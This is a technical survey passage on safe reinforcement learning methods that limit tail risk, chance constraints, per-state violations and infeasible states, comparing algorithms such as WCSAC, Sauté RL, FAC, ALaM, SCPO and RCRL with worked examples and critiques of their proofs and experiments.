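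If the cost has an exponential tail, it exceeds its CVaR with probability α/e, or 1.8% for α = 0.05. Keswani and colleagues give a similar bound with 1 − α in place of α. At α = 0.1 their bound is 33%, weaker than the 10% that the CVaR constraint guarantees for every distribution.

A limit on the mean also limits CVaR, but only loosely. If costs are non-negative, CVaR_α(C) is at most the mean divided by α. In the example, CVaR equals this bound, 1.4/0.05 = 28. To guarantee a 5% CVaR of at most 10 through the mean alone, a designer would have to lower the limit on the mean to 0.5.

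### Critics that learn the distribution of cost

A *critic* is a network that estimates future reward or cost from a state-action pair. A *distributional critic* estimates the whole distribution rather than only the mean, which is enough to compute CVaR. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) used a distributional critic for returns to avoid estimating CVaR from many long runs.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does it for costs. Its critic predicts the mean μ(s, a) and the variance v(s, a) of the future cost and treats the distribution as normal. The CVaR is then

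μ + ( φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α )·√v,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor before √v is 2.06 for α = 0.05 and 2.67 for α = 0.01.

The cost distribution in the example has a standard deviation of 10.1, so the normal approximation gives a 5% CVaR of 22 instead of 28. For the worst 1%, it gives 28 instead of 100. The approximation is thus least accurate for the rarest and most severe outcomes.

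Later methods learn quantiles instead. To learn the 0.9-quantile, training penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The total penalty is smallest when 10% of the observed costs lie above the estimate. CVaR is then the average of the highest quantiles.

This avoids assuming a normal distribution, but the critic needs enough quantiles. With 16 equally spaced quantiles, the highest is at level 0.97, where the example cost is 10, so the critic would never represent the cost of 100. With 100 quantiles, the top five are four 10s and one 100, which average 28.

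Keswani and colleagues' algorithm, SL-SAC, draws random quantile levels from the tail. They prove that if the root-mean-square error of the quantiles is e, the error in CVaR is at most e/√α. A quantile error of 1 can therefore produce a CVaR error of up to 3.2 at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.01. SL-SAC also sets its Lagrange multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimate, so a critic that underestimates the tail cannot keep the multiplier low.

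Across ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SL-SAC had a lower mean cost than WCSAC on six, the same on one and a higher one on three, and it earned more reward on nine. These results include only mean costs, so they do not show whether SL-SAC limited rare, severe costs. The method in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) performed about as well as WCSAC, but that comparison also shows little about rare, severe costs because it set the CVaR level at 0.9, which averages over nearly all outcomes.

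A limit on the critic's CVaR also differs from a limit on the CVaR of whole episodes, and can be stricter or more lenient. *GIN* (2022), a study of autonomous driving, writes the WCSAC constraint as a limit d on the CVaR of future cost at each state-action pair the policy visits. Suppose that 1% of episodes reach a narrow bridge, where the agent incurs a cost of 100 with probability 0.5, and that there are no other costs. The 5% CVaR is 100 at the bridge but 10 for whole episodes, because only 0.5% of episodes have any cost. Conversely, under a limit of 25, an agent that has already incurred a cost of 24 still satisfies the constraint if the CVaR of its future cost is 20, because the critic estimates only future cost.

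### Do these methods control the tail?

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs. They compared WCSAC with their own OQ-SAC, which combines quantile critics with exploration towards actions that may have high reward and low cost. Their baseline was SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the average cost. The table gives the CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes, with a limit of 25, on tasks where the cost is the number of steps above a speed limit.

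| Robot | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 597 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Walker2D | 6.8 | 34.3 | 10.7 |
| Hopper | 97 | 180 | 1.0 |

On Ant, WCSAC kept its cost low but failed to do the task, with a return of −683 compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC. OQ-SAC kept the CVaR of its cost within the limit in every training run except one on Walker2D, where it was 28.3.

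The CVaR penalty may not be the reason for OQ-SAC's success. A version that penalised the mean cost instead was also safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two robots on which Tetteh and Fleming tried it. SAC-Lagrangian also produced tail-safe policies on both robots when they trained it with a limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although they did only one training run per setting.

On four navigation tasks with many hazards, no method kept the tail of the cost distribution within the limit. OQ-SAC's CVaR ranged from 204 to 468, and its average return never exceeded 5. In four other families of methods, including quantile critics, stronger penalties reduced the return to almost nothing before the tail came near the limit.

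Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail of the cost distribution only if episodes that are both safe and rewarding occur often. OQ-SAC stayed within the cost limit in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, with a median return of 2,931. On one of the navigation tasks, only 7% of its episodes stayed within the limit. The evidence is a correlation across eight tasks, and all the successes were in locomotion.

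### Putting the remaining budget into the state

The strictest distributional constraint requires the total cost to stay within d with probability one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce it by telling the policy how much of the cost budget remains. They add a variable z to the state, with

z₀ = d and zₜ₊₁ = ( zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ) ) / γ.

Dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget to the next step's costs, so the same update rule applies at every step. With d = 10 and γ = 0.9, a first cost of 4 leaves z₁ = 6/0.9 = 6.67, and a second cost of 6 leaves z₂ = 0.67/0.9 = 0.74. The discounted total, 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, is within the budget.

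Costs are non-negative, so once the remaining budget z falls below zero, it stays there. The total cost therefore stays within d exactly when zₜ ≥ 0 at every step. The method replaces the reward with a penalty of −n whenever z is negative. An ordinary algorithm can then train on the extended state (s, z) without a multiplier.

Sootla and colleagues prove their results for continuous states and actions, provided that the set of actions is compact and the rewards and transitions satisfy mild continuity conditions. For each finite penalty n, some optimal policy depends only on s and z. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those for an infinite penalty. If the problem with an infinite penalty has an optimal policy of finite value, that policy is also optimal for the problem in which the constraint must hold with probability one.

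In practice, n is finite, so the agent can still gain by risking a rare violation. Suppose a shortcut raises the return by 1 with probability 0.999 and breaks the budget with probability 0.001. The agent gains by taking it unless the total penalty is at least 999. But very large penalties cause numerical problems. On a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again.

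The experiments tested each method on 100 episodes for each of five training runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC that included the budget in the state kept every test episode within the limit, while CPO and the versions with a Lagrange multiplier did not. However, 500 episodes without a violation only show that the violation probability is probably below 0.6%.

On the double pendulum, methods that limit the average cost met the limit because low costs from some starting positions offset high costs from others. When the state did not include z, the remaining cost budget, the policy left part of the budget unused and did worse at its task. On Safety Gym tasks with 46 or 56 state variables, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. A CVaR constraint on the worst 1% of outcomes left more outliers on these tasks and failed on a robot arm.

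Because the budget is an input, the same policy can be used with several cost limits. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with random budgets between 5 and 100 and tested it at 40, 60 and 80. It had fewer violations than a policy trained at 60 and reused at 40 and 80. The method does not prevent violations during training, and each additional constraint adds a state variable. Tetteh and Fleming's navigation experiments included four versions of this method, none of which controlled the tail of the cost distribution.

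The penalty also does not depend on the size of a violation. A policy that exceeds the budget by 1 early in the episode receives −n at every later step, while one that exceeds it by 100 on the last step receives almost no penalty. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) instead limits the expected excess, E[max(C − b, 0)], where b is the budget. Its agent, UCP, has the running total in its state and learns the cost distribution with a quantile critic. In the example distribution, a budget of 25 gives an expected excess of 0.01 × 75 = 0.75.

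Setting ν = b in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that a limit on the excess also limits the tail:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ b + E[ max(C − b, 0) ] / α.

With b = 25 and α = 0.1, an expected excess of 0.5 caps the CVaR at 30. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report an expected excess close to zero on a task in which a car must reach goals among hazards, with a relatively small loss of return compared with limiting the mean. UCP achieved higher returns than all the baselines on all sixteen navigation tasks they tested. Tetteh and Fleming tested neither UCP nor that car task, so their negative results may not extend to it.

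*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same extended state for offline learning, where whether a state is safe depends on the remaining budget.

### Which formulations imply which

Wachi and colleagues' survey compares seven constraints. With cₜ for the cost at step t and ξ for a threshold, they are:

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σₜ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ ξ |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[ Σₜ γᵗ·1(sₜ unsafe) ] ≤ ξ |
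| Joint chance | Pr( any sₜ unsafe ) ≤ ξ |
| Expected cost at each step | E[ cₜ ] ≤ ξₜ for all t |
| Total cost with probability one | Pr( Σₜ γᵗcₜ ≤ ξ ) = 1 |
| Step cost with probability one, fixed threshold | Pr( cₜ ≤ ξ ) = 1 for all t |
| Step cost with probability one, varying threshold | Pr( cₜ ≤ ξₜ ) = 1 for all t |

Some constraints directly imply others. A limit that holds with probability one also holds on average, both for the total cost and for the cost at each step. A limit on visits to unsafe states is a limit on total cost in which each visit to an unsafe state has a cost of 1. Without discounting, this limit also implies the joint chance constraint, by the union bound. A fixed threshold is a special case of a varying one.

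The survey goes further and treats the two constraints with varying thresholds as the most general. Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget from Sauté RL, which they write as ηₜ. The total cost stays within ξ exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. Taking averages, they rewrite the limit on expected total cost as

E[ cₜ ] ≤ E[ ηₜ ] for all t.

However, the threshold on the right depends on the policy, because the policy determines how much of the budget has been used by step t. Fixed thresholds cannot replace it. Suppose an episode has two steps, no discounting and a limit of 1 on the total cost. Policies with costs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both meet the limit. Fixed thresholds that admit both must be at least 1 at each step, so they also admit a policy with costs (1, 1), whose total is 2. The rewriting is correct as an identity, but a designer cannot specify its thresholds before choosing the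 policy.

When the constraint must hold with probability one, the threshold ηₜ varies between episodes because it depends on the costs so far. The agent can observe those costs, so adding the remaining budget to the state makes ηₜ a function of the state.

### Certificates for chance constraints

The remaining budget also makes it possible to compute the probability of a violation recursively. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, do this for a limit on total discounted cost:

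Pr( Σₜ γᵗcₜ > d ) ≤ δ.

Let q(s, b, h) be the probability of exceeding the budget from state s at step h, when b units remain. If the policy takes action a at a discounted cost of w units, then

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·q(s′, b − w, h + 1),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and q = 1 once the budget is negative.

Suppose that each of three steps independently costs one unit with probability 0.1 and the budget is one unit. If the first step costs nothing, the budget is exceeded only if both remaining steps are costly, which has probability 0.01. If the first step costs one unit, the budget is exceeded if either remaining step is costly, which has probability 0.19. The total probability of exceeding the budget is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028, the chance of at least two costly steps out of three.

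To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and each cost up, so the result can only overstate the true risk. They also cut off the episode once the remaining discounted cost is negligible, which takes 922 steps for γ = 0.99 and a remainder of at most 0.01.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the program estimates them from samples and puts a KL limit around the estimate at each state-action pair. Each step of the recursion then uses the worst distribution within that limit. With high probability, the resulting *certificate* is an upper bound on the violation probability for all the deterministic policies it covers at once, so the same samples can check every candidate. The number of samples needed grows like

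|S||A|·( 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the permitted loss of return and ρ is a safety margin in the violation probability. A lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that each pair has only a few possible next states, and that some solver can find the best certified policy.

Lu and Yi tested the method on a battery in a simulated power grid with 14 connection points, where the probability of excessive overload had to stay below 15%. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, all 60 trials found the best policy, with a return of 4.464. The comparison method limited the expected cost to 0.15·d, where d is the threshold for excessive overload. By Markov's inequality, this guarantees the same limit on the probability. The comparison method's best possible return was 4.455, only 0.2% lower, but even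 with 10,000 samples per pair, it found no policy that it could certify.

The theory covers only finite state and action spaces. In a continuous space, the table would need a grid over both the states and the budget, which is practical only when there are few state variables. Lu and Yi also give a policy gradient method that needs no transition model, but they state it for the same finite setting and prove only that it approaches a point where the optimality conditions nearly hold.

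One part of that second method, the test after training, does carry over to continuous spaces. The program runs the trained policy on fresh episodes and accepts it only if the measured violation rate is at least ρ/2 below δ. For one constraint, with ρ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this test takes about 74,000 episodes, regardless of the space's dimension.

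## Can a learned function enforce a limit at each state?

A limit on the probability or tail of the cost still applies to episodes pooled from all starting states. A policy that always crashes from one starting state can therefore meet a 5% limit on the crash probability if only 1% of episodes begin there. To rule this out, a designer can set a limit at every state and train a *multiplier network*, a neural network that outputs a separate Lagrange multiplier λ(s) for each state s.

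### How one network replaces infinitely many multipliers

Let g(s) be the violation at state s, meaning the expected cost from s onwards minus the limit. It is negative where the policy stays within the limit. The agent maximises

J(π) − E[ λ(s)·g(s) ],

where E averages over sampled states. A single multiplier would give the penalty λ·E[ g(s) ], which averages the violations first. The two are related by

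E[ λ(s)·g(s) ] = E[ λ(s) ]·E[ g(s) ] + Cov( λ(s), g(s) ),

where the covariance is positive if the multiplier is high at the states with large violations.

Suppose the agent visits two states equally often, with costs of 0.2 and 1.8 and a limit of 1. The violations g(s) are −0.8 and 0.8, which average to zero, so the policy satisfies the averaged constraint and a single multiplier never changes. With separate multipliers, each update adds a multiple of g(s) to λ(s) and replaces any negative result with zero. λ therefore stays at zero at the first state and rises at the second. When it reaches 2 there, the average penalty is ½ × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8. All of this comes from the covariance between λ and g, because the average violation is zero.

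A real network cannot return arbitrary values at every state. If it can represent only a certain class of functions, and can scale them up freely, the penalty enforces

E[ λ(s)·g(s) ] ≤ 0 for every λ in that class.

If λ can only be a constant, the result is the averaged constraint. If λ can take a different value in each of ten regions, the constraint limits the average cost within each region. Only allowing λ to be any non-negative function gives the pointwise constraint, and even then the limit can be violated on a set of states with probability zero. A neural network lies between these extremes. If a violation covers a region too small for the network to give it a separate value of λ, low costs nearby can still offset it.

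### A minimum speed for a walking robot

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained a multiplier network for constraints at each state. They reverse the usual roles of reward and cost, so the agent minimises a cost, such as motor power, while the reward must stay above a minimum r̄:

E[ Q_r(s, a) ] ≥ r̄ / (1 − γ) at every state s that the policy visits.

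Q_r is the expected discounted reward from the state-action pair onwards, and the average is over the policy's actions. One network outputs Q_r, the corresponding value for the cost, and the multiplier λ(s). Bohez and colleagues assume that nearby states have similar multipliers, so the network can estimate λ(s) at states that were not in its training data.

A large λ can destabilise training, so the method rescales the objective, giving the constraint a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, for example, the constraint gets 99% of the weight. The method also caps λ.

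The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, which had to walk over rough ground at 0.5 metres per second or more. With a single multiplier, training swung between walking too slowly and walking too fast at high power. With a multiplier for each state, the speed followed the target more closely and the power was slightly lower. At this target, the method exceeded the minimum speed by 0.05 metres per second on average, with a power penalty of 143 watts. The best of four fixed penalty weights exceeded it by 0.13 metres per second, with a power penalty of 251 watts. The largest weight made the robot stand still.

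Bohez and colleagues' constraint limits a discounted average of future speeds, although they describe it as holding at each step. With γ = 0.99, a robot that alternates each step between standing still and moving at 1.02 metres per second meets a minimum of 0.5 metres per second from both states.

A real robot arm also learned to move a cube to a target while a camera kept the cube in view at least 95% of the time. The arm learned to keep the cube visible before it learned to reach the target. It followed the outline of the obstacles and turned its wrist so that the cube faced the camera.

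### A limit for every starting state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, apply multiplier networks to safety costs. Their algorithm, FAC, requires

V_C(s) ≤ d for every feasible starting state s,

where V_C(s) is the policy's expected discounted cost from s, and a state is feasible if some policy can keep this cost within d. They call this *statewise safety*. It gives each starting state its own CMDP limit, so individual steps may still have high costs.

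In theory, the penalty would be a sum over all feasible starting states. That set is unknown, and the algorithm cannot sum over a continuum of states, so it averages over sampled states. Ma and colleagues justify this by noting that multiplying a constraint by a positive probability does not change which policies satisfy it. Their theorem concerns starting states, but the algorithm samples from all recorded states and so treats each as a possible start.

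They also prove that, if all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the limit at each start also meets the average limit. A further theorem states that the best statewise policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the average limit. It cannot earn more, because the statewise policies are a subset of those that meet the average limit. The proof uses a lemma that minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a concave function of the other, but the result is actually convex. For example, minimising x² + y² over y leaves x².

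In experiments on three robots with a speed limit, FAC had the highest return of the four methods tested, and its average speeds stayed below the limit. On two navigation tasks, at most 10% of actions were allowed to be dangerous, which corresponds to d = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The table gives the final return and the number of test episodes, out of 100, with more than 10% dangerous actions. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian use a single multiplier.

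| Method | Point robot, return | Point robot, episodes over the limit | Car, return | Car, episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 17.1 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 73 | 18.6 | 77 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 52 | 12.5 | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 66 | 11.0 | 47 |

With TRPO-Lagrangian, the values of V_C on the point robot's task clustered around the limit of 10, so about half of the sampled states exceeded it. With FAC, most values were below the limit.

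Part of this gain may come from FAC being more cautious overall. Its average share of dangerous actions was about 6%, well below the permitted 10%, and its returns were the lowest in the table. Ma and colleagues did not test whether a single multiplier with a stricter limit would work equally well, as it did on two of Tetteh and Fleming's robots. FAC also uses a different base algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which can reuse old data.

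### Why multiplier networks oscillate

Ma and colleagues report that FAC tends to oscillate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this partly to the delay before a multiplier responds to violations. A single multiplier has the same problem, but a network makes it worse because an update at one state changes λ at others.

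The size of this effect follows from the update rule. The usual method, *gradient ascent*, changes the network's weights by α·g(s′)·∇λ(s′) for each sampled state s′, where α is the step size. To first order, this changes the multiplier at another state s by

α·g(s′)·∇λ(s)ᵀ∇λ(s′).

Suppose two equally weighted states have violations of −0.2 and 0.8. Let the product of gradients be 1 for each state with itself and 0.8 between the two. With α = 1, the multiplier at the first state changes by ½(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.22, so it rises even though the policy is within the limit there. If each state had its own stored multiplier, the one at the first state would have fallen or stayed at zero.

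The method of Zhang and colleagues, ALaM, makes two changes. The first is a quadratic penalty, which gives the violation at each state an effective weight of

max( 0, λ(s) + ρ·g(s) ),

where ρ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 2, a violation of 0.3 raises the weight to 1.1 at once, before the program updates the multiplier. At a state with g = −0.4, the weight is zero.

The second change is that ALaM trains the multiplier network by least squares, with the expression above as the target. Where the target is positive, the error is ρ·g(s), so the first regression step moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent. Regression and gradient ascent differ where the target is cut off at zero, and in later steps if the target stays fixed.

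Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that every limit point of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the networks represent all functions exactly, that the program finds the best policy for each set of multipliers, and that the cost from each state is convex in the policy. Convexity fails in simple cases. For example, a car can safely steer left or right around an obstacle, but the average of the two steering angles takes it into the obstacle.

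The theory also allows no violations. It measures g by the discounted number of future violations, which is never negative, so the multiplier's target can never fall below its current value. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a discounted number of 0.1 by default in their experiments, which permits violations on one step in a thousand when γ = 0.99.

The evaluation of ALaM covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of four million steps for each. All the methods with multipliers used SAC, which removes one weakness of the original FAC comparison. When each task's results were scaled to a common range, ALaM had the highest average return and the lowest average cost. FAC's multiplier network oscillated strongly, and on the harder tasks its policies were too conservative to earn much reward. Replacing ALaM's regression with gradient ascent also increased oscillation and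 worsened performance. The results are learning curves, which do not show how often individual states exceeded the limit.

### Limiting the largest cost in an episode

Another approach needs no multiplier for each state. If the largest cost in an episode is at most w, then so is every other cost. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this maximum into a sum so that standard methods can handle it. They add the largest cost so far, mₜ, to the state and define the increment

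Dₜ = max( cₜ − mₜ, 0 ), with mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + Dₜ.

If the costs are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, and m starts at zero, the increments are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. They add up to 0.7, the largest cost. The program needs m in the state because the same cost gives a different increment depending on what came before. The result is a *maximum Markov decision process*, with the constraint

M(π) = E[ Σₜ Dₜ ] ≤ w.

Limiting M(π), the expected maximum step cost in an episode, is stricter than limiting the expected cost of each step. For example, if a cost of 1 occurs at one of two steps, chosen at random, each step has an expected cost of 0.5, but the maximum is always 1. Because M(π) is an average over episodes, a limit on it still permits rare, severe costs.

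The algorithm, SCPO, adapts CPO's trust region to this sum. For an episode with steps 0 to H, each update from π to π′ must satisfy

M(π) + Σₜ E[ A_D(sₜ, a) ] + 2(H + 1)·ε_D·√(δ/2) ≤ w.

The states come from runs of π and include m, while the actions come from π′. A_D is the advantage for the increments, ε_D is the largest absolute value of its average under π′ at any state, and δ limits the KL divergence between the policies. The last term accounts for the change in which states the agent visits. Zhao and colleagues conclude that M(π′) ≤ w after every exact update.

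The derivation contains an error in the conversion to KL divergence, which treats the state weights as adding up to one when they add up to the number of steps, H + 1. Correcting this multiplies the last term by √(H + 1), or about 32 for 1,000 steps. Even without the correction, the term is large unless ε_D is tiny. With 1,000 steps, δ = 0.02 and ε_D = 0.0001, the uncorrected term is 0.02, while the measured M(π) on one task was between 0.01 and 0.05.

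The program also has to learn the expected future increments, which are zero once the largest cost has occurred, so most training examples are zeros. Zhao and colleagues discarded enough zeros to leave equal numbers of zero and non-zero examples, which raised the return and lowered the cost on a drone task.

The SCPO paper compares the method with eight others on 14 tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting pillars. Every method with a constraint had a limit of zero. The table gives the average total cost per episode on four tasks, each with eight hazards. All these methods build on TRPO, which has no safety constraint.

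| Robot | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | FAC | CPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.294 | 0.143 |
| Drone | 0.456 | 0.196 | 0.107 | 0.694 | 0.048 |
| Four-legged | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.096 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Two-legged | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.055 |

SCPO had the lowest total cost on 12 of the 14 tasks and the lowest cost per step during training on all of them. On the four tasks in the table, its return was at most 3% below TRPO's. In another test, with a humanoid robot, SCPO again had the lowest cost per step, but several other methods had a lower total cost. The robot took longer routes around the hazards, which made the episodes longer.

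These experiments do not compare the two kinds of limit, because when costs are non-negative and the limit is zero, the expected total and the expected maximum rule out exactly the same policies. SCPO's advantage must therefore come from how it trains the policy. Zhao and colleagues measured the largest cost per episode only for SCPO, on three tasks.

The same tests do provide evidence for multiplier networks, because FAC and TRPO-Lagrangian share a base algorithm here. FAC had the lower total cost on 12 of the 14 tasks. However, each result is an average of only two training runs, and the methods used different learning rates for their multipliers.

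### From the expected maximum to its probability

A limit on the average of the largest cost says little about its spread. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, add the variance. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the largest cost in an episode. Their algorithm, ASCPO, requires

μ + k·σ² ≤ w,

where a larger k gives more confidence. By Cantelli's inequality, any random quantity exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + t²). Setting t = kσ² gives

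Pr( largest cost ≤ w ) ≥ 1 − 1/(k²σ² + 1).

With μ = 0.02, σ² = 0.01 and k = 30, the left-hand side of the constraint is 0.32, and the largest cost stays below that value with at least 90% probability.

The confidence depends on the variance, which differs between policies, so Zhao and colleagues state the confidence for the smallest variance that any policy can have. If that variance is 0.0001, k = 30 guarantees a confidence of only 8%. If some policy always has the same largest cost, such as one that never moves a car, the smallest variance is zero and so is the guaranteed confidence. A limit on μ + kσ would avoid this problem, because the confidence would be 1 − 1/(k² + 1) for every policy.

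To predict the variance of a new policy, ASCPO splits it into two parts:

- the average variance among episodes from the same starting state;
- the variance of the average between starting states.

If the largest cost is always 0 from half of the starts and always 0.2 from the others, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues derive an upper bound for each part and conclude that every exact update keeps the largest cost within w with the chosen probability. The proof does not hold as printed. The bounds start from a discounted version, in which one term grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In the undiscounted version, the corresponding term is negative for episodes longer than one step, so it tightens a bound that it should loosen.

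The implementation departs from the theory. The method is designed to control the worst state, but its bounds contain maxima over all states, which are hard to estimate. The program therefore replaces some of these maxima with averages over states and treats other terms as settings for the user to tune. Zhao and colleagues found that the averages made training more stable, and they compare the change to the one Schulman and colleagues made in TRPO.

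### States that the agent seldom visits

A multiplier network learns only from the states in its data. FAC and ALaM both draw batches of 256 recorded states, so a region with 0.1% of those states appears in about one batch in four. Between those batches, updates at other states still change λ there.

Learning to avoid a hazard can make this worse, because new data near the hazard become scarce and the network may no longer output the high multipliers that kept the agent away. Zhang and colleagues identify this forgetting as one cause of the oscillation.

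Zhang and colleagues also plotted the multipliers for speeds that the agent rarely reached in training. In a task with obstacles, ALaM gave high values around each obstacle, and this area grew with speed, as braking distances do. FAC's network gave almost uniformly high values at high speed. The plots suggest that ALaM generalises better, but the team did not compare them with a calculation of which states are dangerous.

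### Multipliers that grow without limit

At states from which the car cannot stop in time, every update raises λ. A multiplier network also spreads this growth to neighbouring states, including some from which the car can still stop. Bohez and colleagues cap λ, which limits the growth, but the penalty can still spread. They suggest lowering the required reward at states where the agent cannot reach it.

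Ma and colleagues use the multiplier's growth to identify infeasible states. They take a multiplier of zero to mean that a state is safely within the limit, a moderate value to mean that it is on the boundary, and a value above a threshold to mean that it is infeasible. For the navigation tasks, they set the threshold at 2, based on the relative sizes of the reward and cost gradients. In one episode, the multiplier exceeded 2 while moving blocks were in the robot's way. The robot turned aside and waited, and the multiplier fell once the blocks had moved.

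A high multiplier can also mean that the policy has not yet learned to stay within the limit. Suppose λ starts at zero and each update adds 0.01 times the violation. λ then reaches 2 after 400 updates at an infeasible state with a violation of 0.5, but after only 40 at a feasible state where an untrained policy exceeds the limit by 5. λ may also have to stay above 2 at some feasible states, if breaking the limit there earns enough reward.

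A braking task would allow an exact check of FAC's multipliers, because the stopping distance determines which states are feasible. Ma and colleagues ran such a task with 10,000 starting states, but only to show that a policy trained with an average limit crashes from some states where it could have stopped. They did not compare the multipliers with the known boundary between feasible and infeasible states.

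## How can an agent avoid states from which a violation is unavoidable?

For a car driving towards a wall, elementary mechanics gives the exact boundary between feasible and infeasible states. Suppose the road is wet, so that full braking slows the car by only b = 5 metres per second squared. From speed v, the car takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/(2b) metres. It avoids the wall only if this is at most the distance x:

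v² ≤ 2bx.

A car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If a wall is only 8 metres away at that speed, the car has not yet violated the constraint against hitting it, but it will hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second even if it brakes fully.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma et al., 2022) distinguishes safe states from feasible ones. A state is *safe* if it satisfies the constraint h(s) ≤ 0 now. The *feasible set* of a policy contains the states from which that policy satisfies the constraint at every future step. A driving policy that never presses the brake pedal more than halfway needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, which is farther than a policy that brakes fully, so its feasible set is smaller. The *largest feasible set* contains every state from which at least one policy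 can keep satisfying the constraint. An agent that knows this set has to take the safest action only at the boundary and can pursue reward in the interior.

### One function for every state

Checking feasibility directly would mean checking every future step from each of infinitely many states. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, replaces these checks with the sign of a single function:

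V_h(s) = min over π of max over t of h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s.

V_h(s) is the worst future constraint value under the best policy, so a state is feasible exactly when V_h(s) ≤ 0. This worst value is a maximum over future steps, which *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a way to combine the constraints at infinitely many steps into one.

For the car, let h = −x, and let the calculation run on past the wall, so that a negative x measures the overshoot. Full braking is the safest policy, which gives

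V_h(x, v) = v²/10 − x.

At a distance of 8 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, V_h is 2 because the car would overshoot by 2 metres. At 12 metres and the same speed, V_h is −2 because the car can stop with 2 metres to spare.

To compute V_h without trying every policy, Yu and colleagues use a Bellman equation that Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019 for deterministic dynamics:

V_h(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V_h(s′) }.

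If the car is 12 metres from the wall and leaves the pedal released for a tenth of a second, it ends up 11 metres away at the same speed, where V_h is −1. If it brakes fully instead, it ends up 11.025 metres away at 9.5 metres per second, where V_h is still −2. The smaller value, −2, is greater than h(s) = −12, so the equation returns −2, the correct value at 12 metres.

The value at the next state also shows which actions are allowed. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines an action as feasible if the worst future constraint value can stay at or below zero after it. At 10.5 metres and 10 metres per second, the feasible actions are pedal positions from 0.49 to 1.

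A program cannot rely on this equation as it stands, because some wrong functions satisfy it too. If V_h is 100 at every state and h never exceeds 100, both sides equal 100, so a program that starts from this guess never corrects it. Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }.

The right-hand side is a contraction, so the equation has only one solution. That solution is too optimistic, because the current value h(s) never exceeds the worst future value and mixing it in can only lower the result. For the car at 10 metres per second and γ = 0.99, the exact solution puts the boundary at 9.3 metres instead of 10, so a car 9.5 metres away counts as feasible although it cannot stop. Raising γ to 0.999 moves the boundary to 9.93 metres, but the iteration converges ten times more slowly.

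### Reachability Constrained RL

According to Yu and colleagues, earlier learning methods based on V_h found only the safest policy, which for the car means braking all the time. In their method, Reachability Constrained RL (RCRL), the policy maximises its return from feasible starting states while keeping its own worst future constraint value at or below zero. From infeasible starting states, it ignores reward and minimises the worst violation.

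The feasible starting states are unknown in advance, so RCRL trains a multiplier network λ(s) on all starting states and caps its output at a large value. At infeasible states, the multiplier rises towards the cap and the safety term outweighs the reward. RCRL thus uses the growth that destabilises other multiplier networks, although high values can still spread to nearby feasible states.

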